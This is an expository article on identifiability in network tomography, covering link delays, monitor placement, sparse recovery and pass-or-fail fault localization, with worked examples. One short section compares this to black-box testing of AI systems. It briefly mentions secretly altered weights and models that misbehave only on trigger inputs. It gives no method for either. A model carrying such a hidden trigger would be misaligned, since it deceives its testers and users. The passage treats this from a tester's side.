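# Identifiability in Network Tomography and in Black-Box Tests of AI Systems

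## Inferring hidden states from measurements at the edge

Network tomography is a family of methods for inferring the state of a network's internal links and nodes from measurements between its end points. The hidden state may be the delay on each link, the share of data each link loses, or whether each link works. It is identifiable if only one possible state fits the measurements. The question of identifiability also comes up when a tester can send inputs to an artificial intelligence (AI) system and read its outputs but cannot see inside it.

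Engineers model a network as a graph of nodes (computers, routers, switches) and the links that join them. Data crosses the network in packets, small pieces that each carry a destination address. A component is any hidden part whose state someone wants to infer, usually a link or a node. A monitor is a point that can send or receive measurements. A probe is one test that travels between monitors, and its path is the set of components it passes through. Lawrence, Michailidis and colleagues compare routers to road intersections in *Network Tomography* (2005). Packets queue at each router, and a router with a full queue discards new arrivals. These queues account for the packet losses users see and for much of the delay.

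### Why operators measure from outside

The alternative to inferring a network's internal state from its edge is to collect statistics from every router, which works in a small private network. On the Internet, however, a path usually crosses equipment belonging to several owners. Castro, Coates and colleagues (2004) point out in *Network Tomography* that these owners have little incentive to collect and share statistics and generally treat them as confidential. Collecting statistics from every router would also take a good deal of computation and bandwidth.

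Hop-by-hop tools try to get around this by prompting a response from each router. Every packet carries a counter, the "time to live", which each router should lower by one. The router at which the counter reaches zero drops the packet and returns an error message. Traceroute, the best-known of these tools, sends one packet with the counter at one, the next with the counter at two, and so on, so the error messages list the routers in order and give a delay for each. This method depends on the cooperation of interior routers. Ma, He and colleagues, in *Identifiability of Link Metrics Based on End-to-end Path Measurements*, note that some routers do not support the error messages or give them a different priority from ordinary data, that the outward and return routes may differ, and that security policies may block the measurement. According to Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Network Tomography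 with Path-Centric Graph Neural Network*, network providers often block it to keep their routing strategies confidential.

A traceroute that appears to succeed can still mislead. Kappes, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *TTL Jumps*, found devices that raise a packet's time-to-live (TTL) counter instead of lowering it, most often to 255. Probes don't expire after passing such a device, so traceroute can't show the rest of the path. From one measurement node inside AT&T's network, traces to targets in Brazil, Greece and Hungary shared the same three American hops and then reached their targets at hop four, as though AT&T had a direct connection to each. At least 47 networks contain such devices. Traceroutes inside a cloud provider can show even less. Guo and Su (2025), in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*, wanted to count the routers between data centres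 because routers use most of the power on a network path, but their traceroutes within Google Cloud showed no intermediate hops.

A second reason to measure from outside is that some failures are silent, meaning that the failing component does not report them. This reason would remain even if every router responded to queries. *Detection and Localization of Network Black Holes* (Kompella, Yates and colleagues, 2007) studied a large Internet provider that carried packets through tunnels laid on top of ordinary routing. A tunnel could deliver nothing while every router along the route worked properly, and no alarm went off. Staff needed hours to days to find such faults. The delay has since shrunk, but *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites production measurements in which one class of loss events, which includes silent drops, still took about 161 minutes on average to locate.

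End-to-end measurement avoids both problems because it records only whether and when a packet arrived. It needs no cooperation from devices inside the network and detects a broken tunnel whatever the cause, which is why data centres still rely on it. In Pingmesh, a widely copied design, servers regularly ping one another. *D-Pingmesh* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes active probing as one of the most practical mechanisms available because it requires neither special instruments in the switches nor changes to applications. However, each probe yields only one combined result for everything on its path.

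To interpret those results, an analyst normally needs to know which path each probe took, and traceroute is a common way to find out. Hidden hops therefore hurt end-to-end methods too, though less directly. Hu and colleagues respond by training a neural network to infer the network's layout and performance. But its main output is the performance of unmeasured paths, which can sometimes be predicted without knowing the state of each link.

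### From traffic flows to faulty links

The statistician Yehuda Vardi coined the term "network tomography" in 1996, by analogy with medical tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from measurements made outside it. Vardi's own problem now looks like the reverse, because the operator had traffic counts from inside the network and wanted to know how much traffic flowed between each pair of nodes. There are usually far more pairs than links. *Identifiability of flow distributions from link measurements with applications to computer networks* (Singhal and Michailidis, 2007) gives the example of a network with six nodes and five two-way links, which yields ten counts for thirty unknown flows.

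Ten equations cannot determine thirty unknowns, so Vardi added the assumption that each flow varies at random according to a Poisson distribution, for which the variance equals the mean. The variances and covariances of the counts then provide further equations, and Vardi proved that the average flows were identifiable under this assumption. Lawrence and colleagues report that this first generation of models did not work well on high-speed networks, where real traffic did not quite follow the Poisson distribution or the similar ones that later authors tried.

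By the end of the 1990s, much of the research had turned to what "network tomography" now usually means, which is inferring the delay and loss on each interior link from probes that monitors at the edge send to one another. Lawrence and colleagues call this active tomography, to distinguish it from Vardi's passive kind. They connect the demand for it with services such as Internet telephony and video conferencing, whose providers had to guarantee quality over networks they did not entirely own. The most studied branch, according to *Fundamental Conditions for Additive Network Tomography* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021), deals with additive quantities such as delay, where a path's value is the sum of its links' values. Researchers also began to look for links that had failed outright. In binary tomography, the subject of *Measurement Methods for Fast and Accurate Blackhole Identification with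 Binary Tomography* (Cunha, Teixeira and colleagues), each probe either passes or fails, and the analyst looks for the links that would explain the failures.

### What identifiability means

Suppose the hidden state of all the components is $x$, and $f(x)$ is the complete, noise-free results that the available probes would give in that state. The state is identifiable if $f$ is one-to-one, meaning that $f(x) = f(x')$ only when $x = x'$. When the results are random, $f(x)$ is instead their probability distribution. Singhal and Michailidis note that the data cannot identify the model if two distinct sets of values lead to the same distribution of observable data. Two distinct states with the same $f(x)$ are called observationally equivalent.

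The smallest example has two links in series. Link 1 connects monitor A to a router, and link 2 connects the router to monitor B. Only A and B can send or receive measurements. Every probe crosses both links, so it measures only the sum of their delays, $x_1 + x_2$. If the sum is 10 milliseconds, the delays could be 3 and 7 or 9 and 1, and no probe between A and B can distinguish the two cases. Ma and colleagues observe that if two links always appear together in the measurement paths, even when they are not adjacent, the measurements can identify at most their sum.

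This problem is different from estimation error. Real delays vary, so a single probe might measure 10.4 or 9.7. Averaging thousands of probes will give the total delay as precisely as needed, but it won't reduce the uncertainty about how that total is split between the two links. A different probe would help, such as one that starts at the router in the middle.

*Identifiability in Quantum State, Process, and Network Tomography* (Raghunadhan, De Andrade and colleagues, 2026) shows the same separation in a less obvious case. Its network is a star of three quantum links. Each link has a quality between 0 and 1, which measures how well it preserves the quantum state sent along it, and qualities multiply along a path. One probe crosses links 1 and 2, and the other crosses links 1 and 3. Together the probes cover every link, but qualities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85 give products of 0.72 and 0.68, and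 so do 0.9, 0.8 and about 0.756. The monitors can't distinguish these cases because multiplying link 1's quality by some factor and dividing the other two by the same factor leaves both products unchanged.

The paper also reports the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine each unknown. With two probe paths, it stayed at zero in one direction however many times the measurement was repeated. With a third probe, over link 1 alone, the information grew in every direction with each repetition, and the lower bound on the total variance of the estimates fell in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions. Measurements like these therefore need as many linearly independent probes (probes that are not combinations of the others) as there are components, and covering every component is not enough. The number of independent probes is the rank of the measurement matrix,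 a table of which probe uses which component.

Identifiability depends on the available probes and on which states the analyst is willing to consider. Adding a monitor can make a quantity identifiable, and so can adding an assumption, as Vardi did. One link can be identifiable when its neighbour is not. When identifiability fails, Castro and colleagues write, the analyst can either settle for combinations of the unknowns, such as the sum of two delays, or add statistical assumptions that force a unique answer. The second option makes it easy to mistake the effect of an assumption for a measurement. For the two links in series, a standard least-squares program set to prefer small values will return 5 milliseconds for each, but the even split comes entirely from that preference.

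### Detection, localization and severity

Detection means finding that something is wrong, and localization means finding which component is at fault. A third task is measuring how bad the fault is. These tasks need different amounts of information. If the delay between A and B jumps from 10 to 40 milliseconds, one probe can detect the problem and measure its total size, 30 milliseconds, but no number of probes between A and B can locate it. Pass-or-fail probes may identify the faulty link without showing whether it loses all its packets or only enough to fail the test.

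Most systems that look for silent failures first monitor continuously for any sign of a fault and then try to locate it, according to *Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures*. In the system that Kompella and colleagues built, edge routers probed one another, and a central server collected the failed probes from each 15-minute interval and looked for links that their paths shared. For example, if probes fail on the routes A–G–H–D, F–G–H–C and B–G–H–E, the system reports G–H, the only link on all three.

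But other explanations fit the same data. The links A–G, F–G and B–G might all have broken at once. The system prefers G–H because it looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the evidence, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most likely. This is an assumption about how networks break, and the probes alone could not have justified it. It is reasonable in a well-run backbone, and the method did find the three silent failures for which the researchers had a confirmed diagnosis. However, three is a small number, and most of the remaining evaluation used routing changes and other events that the network had reported by itself.

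Estimating the severity of a fault usually takes more data. Wei and colleagues estimate a loss rate for each suspect interface, so the same model covers dead links and links that drop only some of their packets. But detecting partial loss requires repeated observations, and the fault may end before there are enough of them. Of 1,463 brief link outages in their production data, 96.4% were over within 30 seconds, so an operator who starts looking for the location only after an alarm will often find nothing wrong.

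### The same question for AI systems

In a black-box test of an AI system, the tester chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but does not see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal computations. In the terms of network tomography, each input is a probe, and the interface used to send inputs and receive outputs is the monitor.

Four kinds of hidden fault raise the question of identifiability. One part of a pipeline may fail when the user sees only the final answer, as when a search step fetches the wrong documents for a language model. A company may change the model behind a service's address without announcing it. Someone may have altered the weights of a model whose outputs still look ordinary. Finally, a model may behave well on every input except those containing a trigger, which makes the hidden fault show in the output.

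The pipeline is most like a network because it has separate parts that a request passes through in some order. The other three have no ready-made map of which components a given input tests, and it is not obvious what should count as a component.

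## Additive measurements and independent paths

When delays add up along a path, each probe gives one linear equation, so the question of identifiability becomes whether a system of linear equations has a unique solution. Suppose a network has $n$ links with unknown delays, listed in a vector $\mathbf{w}$. The measurement matrix $R$ has a 1 where a probe (row) crosses a link (column) and a 0 elsewhere. If $\mathbf{c}$ lists the total delays that the probes measure, then

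$$R\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{c}.$$

This equation applies to random link loss as well as delay. The share of packets that survive a path is the product of the shares that survive each link, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The columns could also stand for the stages of an AI pipeline whose running times add up.

Many of the exact results come from Ma and colleagues, who make four assumptions. First, the analyst knows the network's layout. Second, each link has the same delay in both directions. Third, the delays stay constant while the probes run, or the unknowns are long-run averages. Fourth, monitors can choose each probe's route, as long as it starts and ends at different monitors and passes through no node twice. The fourth assumption suits a network under a single administration much better than the open Internet.

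### Changes that no probe registers

If two different sets of delays, $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$, produce the same measurements, their difference $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w}$ satisfies $R\mathbf{z} = 0$. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the null space of $R$. They are the changes in link delays that leave every probe's total unchanged. The delays are identifiable exactly when the null space contains only the zero vector, because adding any other vector in it to one solution gives another that fits the measurements equally well.

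The null space has dimension $n - \operatorname{rank}(R)$, so all $n$ delays are identifiable exactly when $R$ has rank $n$.

A single link's delay is identifiable exactly when its entry is zero in every vector of the null space. For two links in series, the null space consists of the multiples of $(1, -1)$. Neither entry is zero, so neither delay is identifiable.

In a star, three links with delays $a$, $b$ and $c$ meet at a central router, and each has a monitor at its outer tip. No probe can measure a link by itself, but the three pairs of monitors give three sums, in milliseconds:

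$$a + b = 5, \qquad a + c = 7, \qquad b + c = 8.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $2a = 4$. So $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 5$, and no other values fit. Removing the monitor at the tip of the third link eliminates two of the three equations, leaving only $a + b = 5$. The first two links are then in series, and no probe crosses the third.

The same calculation works on larger trees. In *Quantum-Classical Coexistence Network Tomography*, Wang, Chapman and colleagues (2026) first solve the outermost links as the arms of a star. They then remove the contribution of those links from the measurements, treat the links' inner ends as new monitors, and repeat further in. Their quantities multiply along a path, so the value for the first arm is $\sqrt{Q_{ab}Q_{ac}/Q_{bc}}$, where each $Q$ is the result for one pair of monitors. *Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics*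 (2008) cites an older and stronger theorem by Buneman, that the distances between a tree's end points determine both its layout and its link lengths, provided that every interior node joins at least three links.

### Why two monitors are not enough

Most networks are not trees, and extra routes between the same monitors give extra equations. But two monitors can't identify everything, even in a well-connected network. A small example network in *Concentrated Network Tomography and Bound-based Network Tomography* (Feng, 2020) shows why.

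Monitors A and B each connect to two routers, C and D, and a fifth link joins C to D. Let the true delays be 2 for AC, 4 for AD, 6 for CB, 3 for DB and 1 for CD. There are four possible probes:

| Route | Sum of link delays | Measured total |
|---|---|---|
| A–C–B | 2 + 6 | 8 |
| A–D–B | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| A–C–D–B | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 |
| A–D–C–B | 4 + 1 + 6 | 11 |

Four equations cannot determine five unknowns, but the trouble goes deeper than the count. Suppose someone tells the analyst that CD takes 1 millisecond. That leaves four unknowns, two entry links at A and two exit links at B, and still four equations:

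$$AC + CB = 8, \quad AD + DB = 7, \quad AC + DB = 5, \quad AD + CB = 10.$$

The first two add up to 15, and so do the last two, because both pairs contain each link once. Any one of the equations therefore follows from the other three, and the rank is three. Adding some amount $t$ to both entry links and subtracting $t$ from both exit links leaves every total unchanged, because each probe uses one entry link and one exit link. The measurements therefore cannot determine $t$.

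Ma and colleagues show that this happens in every network. Let monitor A have $k_1$ links with delays $x_1, \dots, x_{k_1}$ and monitor B have $k_2$ links with delays $y_1, \dots, y_{k_2}$, and suppose the analyst already knows every delay in between. Subtracting the known part of each route leaves at most $k_1 k_2$ sums of the form $p_{ij} = x_i + y_j$. But

$$p_{ij} = p_{i1} + p_{1j} - p_{11},$$

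so every sum follows from those that use the first entry link or the first exit link. There are $k_1 + k_2 - 1$ of these, and they are independent. The unknowns number $k_1 + k_2$, so the system is always one equation short.

The argument still holds if we add links or routers inside the network or move the monitors. No link that touches a monitor is identifiable, except a direct link from A to B, which a probe can measure directly. Knowing the value of any other link that touches a monitor would fix $t$ and therefore determine the rest of them.

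### Isolating a link in the interior

The undetected change affects only the links next to the monitors, so links further in may still be identifiable. In the five-link network, the interior link CD is identifiable. The routes A–C–D–B and A–D–C–B both cross CD, and together they use each of the other four links once. The routes A–C–B and A–D–B also use each of those four links once, but avoid CD. Subtracting the second pair of totals from the first leaves twice the delay on CD, so that delay is $(6 + 11 - 8 - 7)/2 = 1$.

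Ma and colleagues call such a link a cross-link. In general, a cross-link $y$ joins a node on one route between the monitors to a node on another. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two halves of the first route, and $P_3$ and $P_4$ the two halves of the second, the four probes are

- $A = P_1 + P_2$ and $B = P_3 + P_4$, which stay on their own routes;
- $C = P_1 + y + P_4$ and $D = P_3 + y + P_2$, which switch routes by crossing $y$.

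If $W$ denotes a measured total, then $W_y = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_C + W_D - W_A - W_B)$. The analyst does not need to know the delay of any of the four halves. However, the formula requires that none of the four probes visit a node twice, and some interior links have no suitable set of routes.

For those links there is a second formula. If the analyst already knows the delay of a detour between a link's two ends, one probe over the link and another over the detour, identical elsewhere, will give the link's delay by subtraction. The authors call this kind of link a shortcut. They prove that every interior link is either a cross-link or a shortcut if the network meets two conditions (assuming that the interior is in one piece and that no direct link joins the monitors):

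1. After the removal of any interior link, the network must stay connected if it loses any one further link.
2. After the addition of a direct link between the monitors, the network must stay connected if it loses any two nodes. Graph theorists call this property 3-vertex-connectivity.

Both conditions are also necessary. Suppose that removing two interior links would split the network. If both monitors are on the same side of the split, a probe that goes out over one of these links must return over the other, so it measures only the sum of their delays. If the monitors are on opposite sides, every probe crosses exactly one of the two links. The analyst can then find the difference between their delays but not either delay, because adding $t$ to both and subtracting $t$ from each of A's entry links leaves the totals unchanged.

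The second condition rules out a similar problem with nodes. If two nodes separate some part of the network from both monitors, every useful probe enters that part through one of them and leaves through the other. The two nodes then act as that part's only monitors, and two monitors are not enough.

### Three or more monitors

Ma and colleagues reduce the case of three or more monitors to the case of two. They build an extended graph by adding two imaginary monitors to the network and linking each to every real monitor. Every real link is then in the interior, where the two imaginary monitors can identify it if the conditions hold. With at least three real monitors, the two conditions reduce to one, and every link in the network is identifiable exactly when the extended graph is 3-vertex-connected.

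The imaginary monitors add no information about the real links, because an imaginary route that crosses real links contains a route between two real monitors, which a probe could already measure. Conversely, the cross-link formula recovers each real measurement from four imaginary ones.

The star with three tips passes this test. Its extended graph has six nodes, with the central router and two imaginary monitors in one group and the three tips in the other. Each node links to all three nodes in the other group, so removing any two nodes leaves the rest connected.

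The theorem lets an operator check the map of the network instead of searching through possible probes. Standard algorithms can test 3-vertex-connectivity in time proportional to the number of nodes and links, whereas the number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of links.

### When probes follow other rules

These results depend on which probes the monitors can send. One monitor can be enough if its probes may travel in loops that return to it. In *On Identifying Additive Link Metrics Using Linearly Independent Cycles and Paths*, Gopalan and Ramasubramanian (2012) prove that a single monitor can identify every link by timing such loops if and only if the network stays connected after losing any two links. A loop helps because it leaves the monitor over one of its links and returns over another. In the five-link network, the loop A–C–D–A crosses both of A's entry links,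 so the change that ordinary probes cannot detect would alter the loop's total by $2t$. Adding this measurement to the ordinary ones would identify all five delays. Ma and colleagues exclude loops because real networks usually prohibit routing in them.

Link delays are much harder to identify when they differ by direction. For such networks, Ma and colleagues cite a proof that some link will always be unidentifiable unless every connected node is a monitor. Feng reports that in a network of $N$ nodes, loop timings always fall $N - 1$ equations short of determining every delay. The shortage arises because some changes to the delays don't affect any loop's total. If the delay on every link out of a node rises by $t$ and the delay on every link into it falls by $t$, each loop's total stays the same, because a loop leaves the node as often as it enters. A wrongly set clock at that node would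 have the same effect on one-way timings.

Wang and colleagues found a way around a shortage of this kind. They study optical fibres that carry quantum signals alongside ordinary traffic. The noise in each fibre depends on whether the two travel in the same direction, so a star of three fibres has six unknowns. The six possible probes give only five independent equations. Each probe travels inward on one fibre and outward on another, so scaling all the inward values up and all the outward values down to match leaves every result unchanged. Reversing the ordinary traffic on one fibre gives a sixth independent equation, because a probe crossing that fibre then meets its other noise value. This assumes that the reversal does not change the fibre's two noise values. The test was also partly artificial, because no testbed with several such fibres existed and the team built its star from measurements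 of single fibres.

Electrical networks have a different condition for identifiability, because current divides among all available routes at once and nobody can measure one route at a time. An analyst sets the voltages at the boundary nodes and measures the currents there, and the response matrix records how the currents depend on the voltages. If the five-link network consisted of resistors and only A and B were accessible, the matrix would contain a single independent number, the overall resistance, whereas delay probes give four independent sums. For networks that fit inside a disk without crossing edges and have their boundary nodes on the rim, *Recovering Conductances of Resistor Networks in a Punctured Disk* (2018) recounts that the boundary measurements determine every resistor if and only if the network is "critical". Roughly, a network is critical if removing any edge, either by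 deleting it or by merging its ends, breaks some set of separate connections between boundary nodes. *Circular Planar Resistor Networks with Nonlinear and Signed Conductors* (2012) extends the result to components that do not obey Ohm's law. The analyst needs to know the layout in advance, because boundary measurements cannot recover both the layout and the conductances (*Resistor network approaches to electrical impedance tomography*, 2011).

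### Where to put monitors and which paths to use

An operator who can choose where to put the monitors will want as few as possible. Ma and colleagues derive four rules from the cases in which identification would otherwise fail:

- A node with only one link must be a monitor, because no probe could otherwise cross that link without turning back.
- A node with exactly two links must be a monitor, because probes would otherwise measure only the sum of the two.
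- A part of the network that joins the rest at two nodes needs at least one monitor besides those two.
- A part that joins the rest at a single node needs at least two other monitors.

Their algorithm breaks the network into well-connected parts, adds monitors only where a rule requires one, and then adds more if the total is below three. The resulting placement always identifies every link with as few monitors as possible. The running time is proportional to the size of the network. This efficiency depends on being able to control the routes. When the network determines them, finding the smallest placement is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

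The number of monitors depends heavily on the poorly connected parts of the network. One simulation used networks of 150 nodes, grown by attaching each new node to existing ones. With three links per new node, 87.8% of the networks were 3-vertex-connected and the average number of monitors was three, the minimum. With two links per new node, none were 3-vertex-connected and the average rose to 73.5, about half the nodes.

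Real networks were closer to the second case, mainly because providers have many gateway routers, which connect to customers or other providers and appear on the map as dead ends. On maps of nine Internet providers, the smallest placement used between 15% of nodes (Level3) and 64% (Abovenet). On five more recent maps, it ranged from 110 of 968 nodes to 276 of 325. Choosing monitors at random on the nine provider maps identified every link at most half the time, even when 99% of the nodes were monitors.

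Once the monitors are in place, the operator still has to choose $n$ independent routes from a possibly enormous number. *Efficient Identification of Additive Link Metrics via Network Tomography*, by Ma, He and colleagues, gives an example with nine links and three monitors in which nine probes identify every link metric. Replacing one of the nine routes with another valid route makes the matrix impossible to invert.

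Their method avoids a search by using the star repeatedly. In any identifiable network, each node that is not a monitor has three routes, each to a different monitor, that share only the node itself. Joining these routes in pairs gives three probes and the same three sums as in the star, from which the method computes the delay from the node to each monitor. The method also nests the routes, so that if the route from node $v$ to a monitor passes through its neighbour $u$, then $u$ uses the rest of the same route. The delay on the link between $v$ and $u$ is then the delay from $v$ to the monitor minus the delay from $u$ to the monitor. In simulations on large networks, the method could be more than 100 times faster than the standard alternatives.

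### What remains knowable when equations are missing

Some links can be identifiable even when the rank is below $n$. *Link Identifiability in Communication Networks with Two Monitors*, by Ma, He and colleagues, describes a nine-link network in which two monitors can produce only eight independent probes. The missing equation leaves the four links next to the monitors unidentifiable, but the five interior links are still identifiable.

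They then looked for the best positions for a single pair of monitors on the same nine provider maps. The table compares the results for five of those maps with the number of monitors needed to identify everything.

| Provider | Nodes | Links | Monitors needed for all links | Links identifiable with two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abovenet | 182 | 294 | 117 | 126 (43%) |
| Ebone | 172 | 381 | 55 | 286 (75%) |
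| AT&T | 631 | 2,078 | 208 | 1,708 (82%) |
| Verio | 960 | 2,821 | 408 | 2,210 (78%) |
| Level3 | 624 | 5,298 | 94 | 5,146 (97%) |

For the four largest providers, which include AT&T, Verio and Level3, the search covered only 2,000 random pairs of monitor positions, so better pairs may exist. Even so, two monitors cover all but 152 of Level3's links, and covering those takes another 92 monitors. Complete identifiability looks like a poor target for most operators, unless the links they care about are at the edge. Ma's *Identifiability of link metrics in communication networks* extends the approach to any fixed number of monitors by adding them one at a time, each where it makes the most additional links identifiable. This method is provably optimal if the network would stay connected after losing any single node.

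Before sending any probes, an operator can also calculate how much information will be missing. Gopalan and Ramasubramanian (2014), in *On the Maximum Number of Linearly Independent Cycles and Paths*, define the "link rank" of a network as the largest number of independent paths and loops that a given set of monitors can produce, and compute it in linear time. Subtracting the link rank from $n$ gives the dimension of the null space that remains after every possible probe has been sent.

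Sums and differences of link delays can be identifiable even when the individual delays are not. In the five-link network, the sum of AC and DB is 5 milliseconds whatever the value of $t$. A sum like this may be all an operator needs to check a delay promised to a customer along a route. Feng shows how to place monitors so that chosen routes are identifiable even if some of their links are not, and reports needing up to 40% fewer monitors than methods that identify every link.

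Since no delay can be negative, the measurements also limit the delay on each unidentifiable link to a range. In the five-link network, the delays on the outer links AC, AD, CB and DB are $2 + t$, $4 + t$, $6 - t$ and $3 - t$, so $t$ must lie between −2 and 3. This puts AC between 0 and 5 milliseconds, AD between 2 and 7, CB between 3 and 8, and DB between 0 and 5. If 10 milliseconds is the threshold for a problem, the operator can rule out a problem on all four links without knowing their exact delays.

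The best place to add a monitor can depend on whether the goal is to identify more links or to narrow these ranges. In an example of Feng's with six nodes and ten links, two monitors identify two links, and the ranges for the other eight have a total width of 96. Adding a third monitor at one node leaves two links unidentified, with a total width of 46. Adding it at a different node leaves four unidentified, but with a total width of 16. The second position is worse by the usual count of identifiable links, but an operator would learn more from it about where a serious delay could be.

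### Assuming that few links are slow

Ranges like these assume only that delays cannot be negative. A stronger assumption can replace missing equations. *Sparse Recovery with Graph Constraints* (2012) starts from the observation that only a few bottleneck links have large delays, while the delay elsewhere is close to zero. The unknown vector is then sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, so the analyst looks for a sparse solution among those that fit the measurements.

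Suppose at most $k$ links have a nonzero value. If two different solutions of this kind fit the same measurements, their difference lies in the null space of the measurement matrix and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. A solution with at most $k$ nonzero entries is therefore the only one of its kind if every nonzero vector in the null space has more than $2k$ nonzero entries.

The five-link network allows $k = 1$ but not $k = 2$. Let the unknowns now be changes from the normal delays, positive or negative. The null space consists of multiples of a single vector with four nonzero entries. If AC slows by 2 milliseconds, the totals for A–C–B and A–C–D–B rise by 2 and the other two stay the same, and no other change to a single link would do this. If AC and AD each slow by 2 milliseconds, all four totals rise by 2, as they would if CB and DB had each slowed by 2 instead.

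In larger networks the savings can be considerable. *Compressive Sensing over Graphs* (2010) proves that for a sufficiently well-connected network of $n$ nodes, a number of paths proportional to $k \log n$ is enough to recover any $k$ nonzero link values. *FRANTIC* (2013) includes an extra network-dependent factor in the number of probes it gives for an earlier scheme of this type, so poorly suited layouts can require more. Searching every combination of $k$ links would be slow, so *Compressive Sensing over Graphs* picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which an ordinary optimization program can find. The guarantee assumes that all but at most $k$ link values are exactly zero and that the measurements are noise-free. Real links always have some delay, so an operator would need to subtract a reliable baseline first.

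The assumption can also be wrong without any sign in the data. Suppose that in the five-link network AD becomes 2 milliseconds faster while CB and DB each become 2 milliseconds slower. The four totals change exactly as they would if only AC had slowed by 2 milliseconds. A method that prefers sparse solutions will then attribute the change to AC, the only outer link whose delay did not change, and more probes between A and B will not correct the error.

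## Pass-or-fail probes and simultaneous faults

Boolean network tomography, also called binary tomography, looks for failed components with probes that only pass or fail. In *On Fundamental Bounds of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* (2019), Bartolini, He and colleagues credit the approach to Nick Duffield, who published *Simple Network Performance Tomography* in 2003. The results can come from pings. Burlats, Schaus and Pelsser (2024) note that they can also come from BFD, a protocol that quickly detects failures along a path.

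Let $x_j$ be 1 if component $j$ has failed and 0 if it works. A probe fails if any component on its path has failed, so the result of probe $i$ is

$$b_i = \bigvee_{j \in p_i} x_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's path and $\vee$ is the logical OR. Two slow links delay a packet more than one does, but a path with three failed components gives the same result as a path with one. A pass is therefore much more informative than a failure. It clears every component on the path, whereas a failure shows only that at least one of them is faulty.

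Ma, He and colleagues (2015), in *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements*, use this model for failed nodes and treat a link as an extra node in the middle of a connection. They assume that the analyst knows the layout, the monitors work, and a failed component blocks every probe that crosses it throughout the tests.

### Locating one fault among seven components

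Each component has a code with one digit per probe, which is 1 if the probe crosses the component and 0 if it does not. This code is the component's column in the measurement matrix. Three probes allow seven nonzero codes, and a small network can use all of them. In one such network, component 7 links to components 3, 5 and 6, component 5 also links to 1 and 4, and component 6 also links to 2. The probes take the routes 4–5–7–6, 2–6–7–3 and 1–5–7–3, with monitors attached at the ends of each route.

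| Component | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | crosses | 001 |
| 2 | – | crosses | – | 010 |
| 3 | – | crosses | crosses | 011 |
| 4 | crosses | – | – | 100 |
| 5 | crosses | – | crosses | 101 |
| 6 | crosses | crosses | – | 110 |
| 7 | crosses | crosses | crosses | 111 |

If component 6 fails alone, probes 1 and 2 fail and probe 3 passes. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass gives the code 110, which no other component has. These three probes could not determine seven delays, because the matrix has rank three. They can locate a single fault because assuming at most one fault leaves eight possible states, and three probes have eight possible sets of results.

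Bartolini and colleagues show that a single fault is identifiable exactly when the component's code is non-zero and differs from every other component's code. A component with the code 000 is not identifiable, even if no other component has that code, because its failure gives the same results as no failure. According to Ma and colleagues, a non-zero code lets the operator detect the fault, and a unique code lets the operator locate it.

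### How faults mask one another

When several components fail, the results are the OR of their codes. Suppose components 1 and 2 fail together. Then

$$001 \vee 010 = 011,$$

which is the code of component 3. An operator who assumes a single fault will replace component 3, which was working, and leave both faulty components in place. Repeating the probes beforehand would not help, because the results would be the same every time.

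One fault can also mask another. The only probe that crosses component 4 also crosses component 5, so once 5 has failed, a failure of 4 does not change the probe results ($100 \vee 101 = 101$). This case does less harm, because the operator repairs a faulty component and a new round of probes then reveals the other.

With at most two faults, the seven components have 29 possible fault sets: no fault, seven single faults and 21 pairs. If exactly one probe fails, only one of the 29 fits. If two fail, four fit, and if all three fail, 13 fit. Delay measurements would often separate these cases. If component 1 became 2 milliseconds slower and component 2 became 5 milliseconds slower, the delays on probes 2 and 3 would increase by different amounts, which a slowdown in component 3 alone could not cause.

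### k-identifiability

Ma and colleagues measure how many simultaneous faults a network can have before the probe results become ambiguous. A network is $k$-identifiable if any two different fault sets, each with at most $k$ components, give different results. This requires that, for any two such sets, some probe crosses one and misses the other. The seven-component network is 1-identifiable but not 2-identifiable.

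Their 2014 work applied this definition to whole networks, and the 2015 paper extends it to individual components. A component is $k$-identifiable if, among sets of at most $k$ faults, no set that contains it gives the same results as a set that does not. An operator can then rely on the diagnosis for some components even if others remain ambiguous.

Comparing every pair of fault sets takes far too long in a large network, so Ma and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition: for every set $F$ of at most $k$ components and every component $v$ outside it, some probe crosses $v$ and avoids $F$. This is enough because, given two different fault sets of at most $k$ components, some component $v$ belongs to only one of them. By the condition, some probe crosses $v$ and avoids the other set. This probe fails if the faulty components are the set containing $v$ and passes if they are the other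 set.

The same condition with $k-1$ in place of $k$ is necessary. If every probe through $v$ also crosses at least one component in some set $F$ of $k-1$ components, then the failure of $F$ gives the same results as the failure of $F$ and $v$ together. For $k=1$, the seven-component network meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, because no probe crosses component 4 while avoiding component 5. Every single fault in the network is still identifiable.

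In a network that meets the sufficient condition, the operator can find the faults by elimination. Each passing probe rules out the components on its path as faulty. If there are at most $k$ faults, every working component lies on the path of some passing probe, so only the faulty ones remain. If there are more than $k$ faults, more than $k$ components remain, because no passing probe crosses a faulty one. The operator can therefore check the assumption of at most $k$ faults by counting the components that remain.

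The condition comes from group testing, which looks for a few abnormal items by testing them in batches, as when a laboratory pools blood samples to find a few infected people. Software testers use related designs to find faulty combinations of settings. Unlike a laboratory, which can pool any samples, a network operator can only batch components that lie along an available path. Graph-constrained group testing studies this restriction. Bartolini and colleagues cite work by Cheraghchi and others in which probes follow random walks through a network, with upper bounds on how many probes are needed to locate a given number of faults.

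### Counting the probes

Even with complete freedom of choice, $m$ probes have only $2^m$ possible sets of results. Each fault set needs its own, so a network of $n$ components can be $k$-identifiable only if

$$2^m \geq \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}.$$

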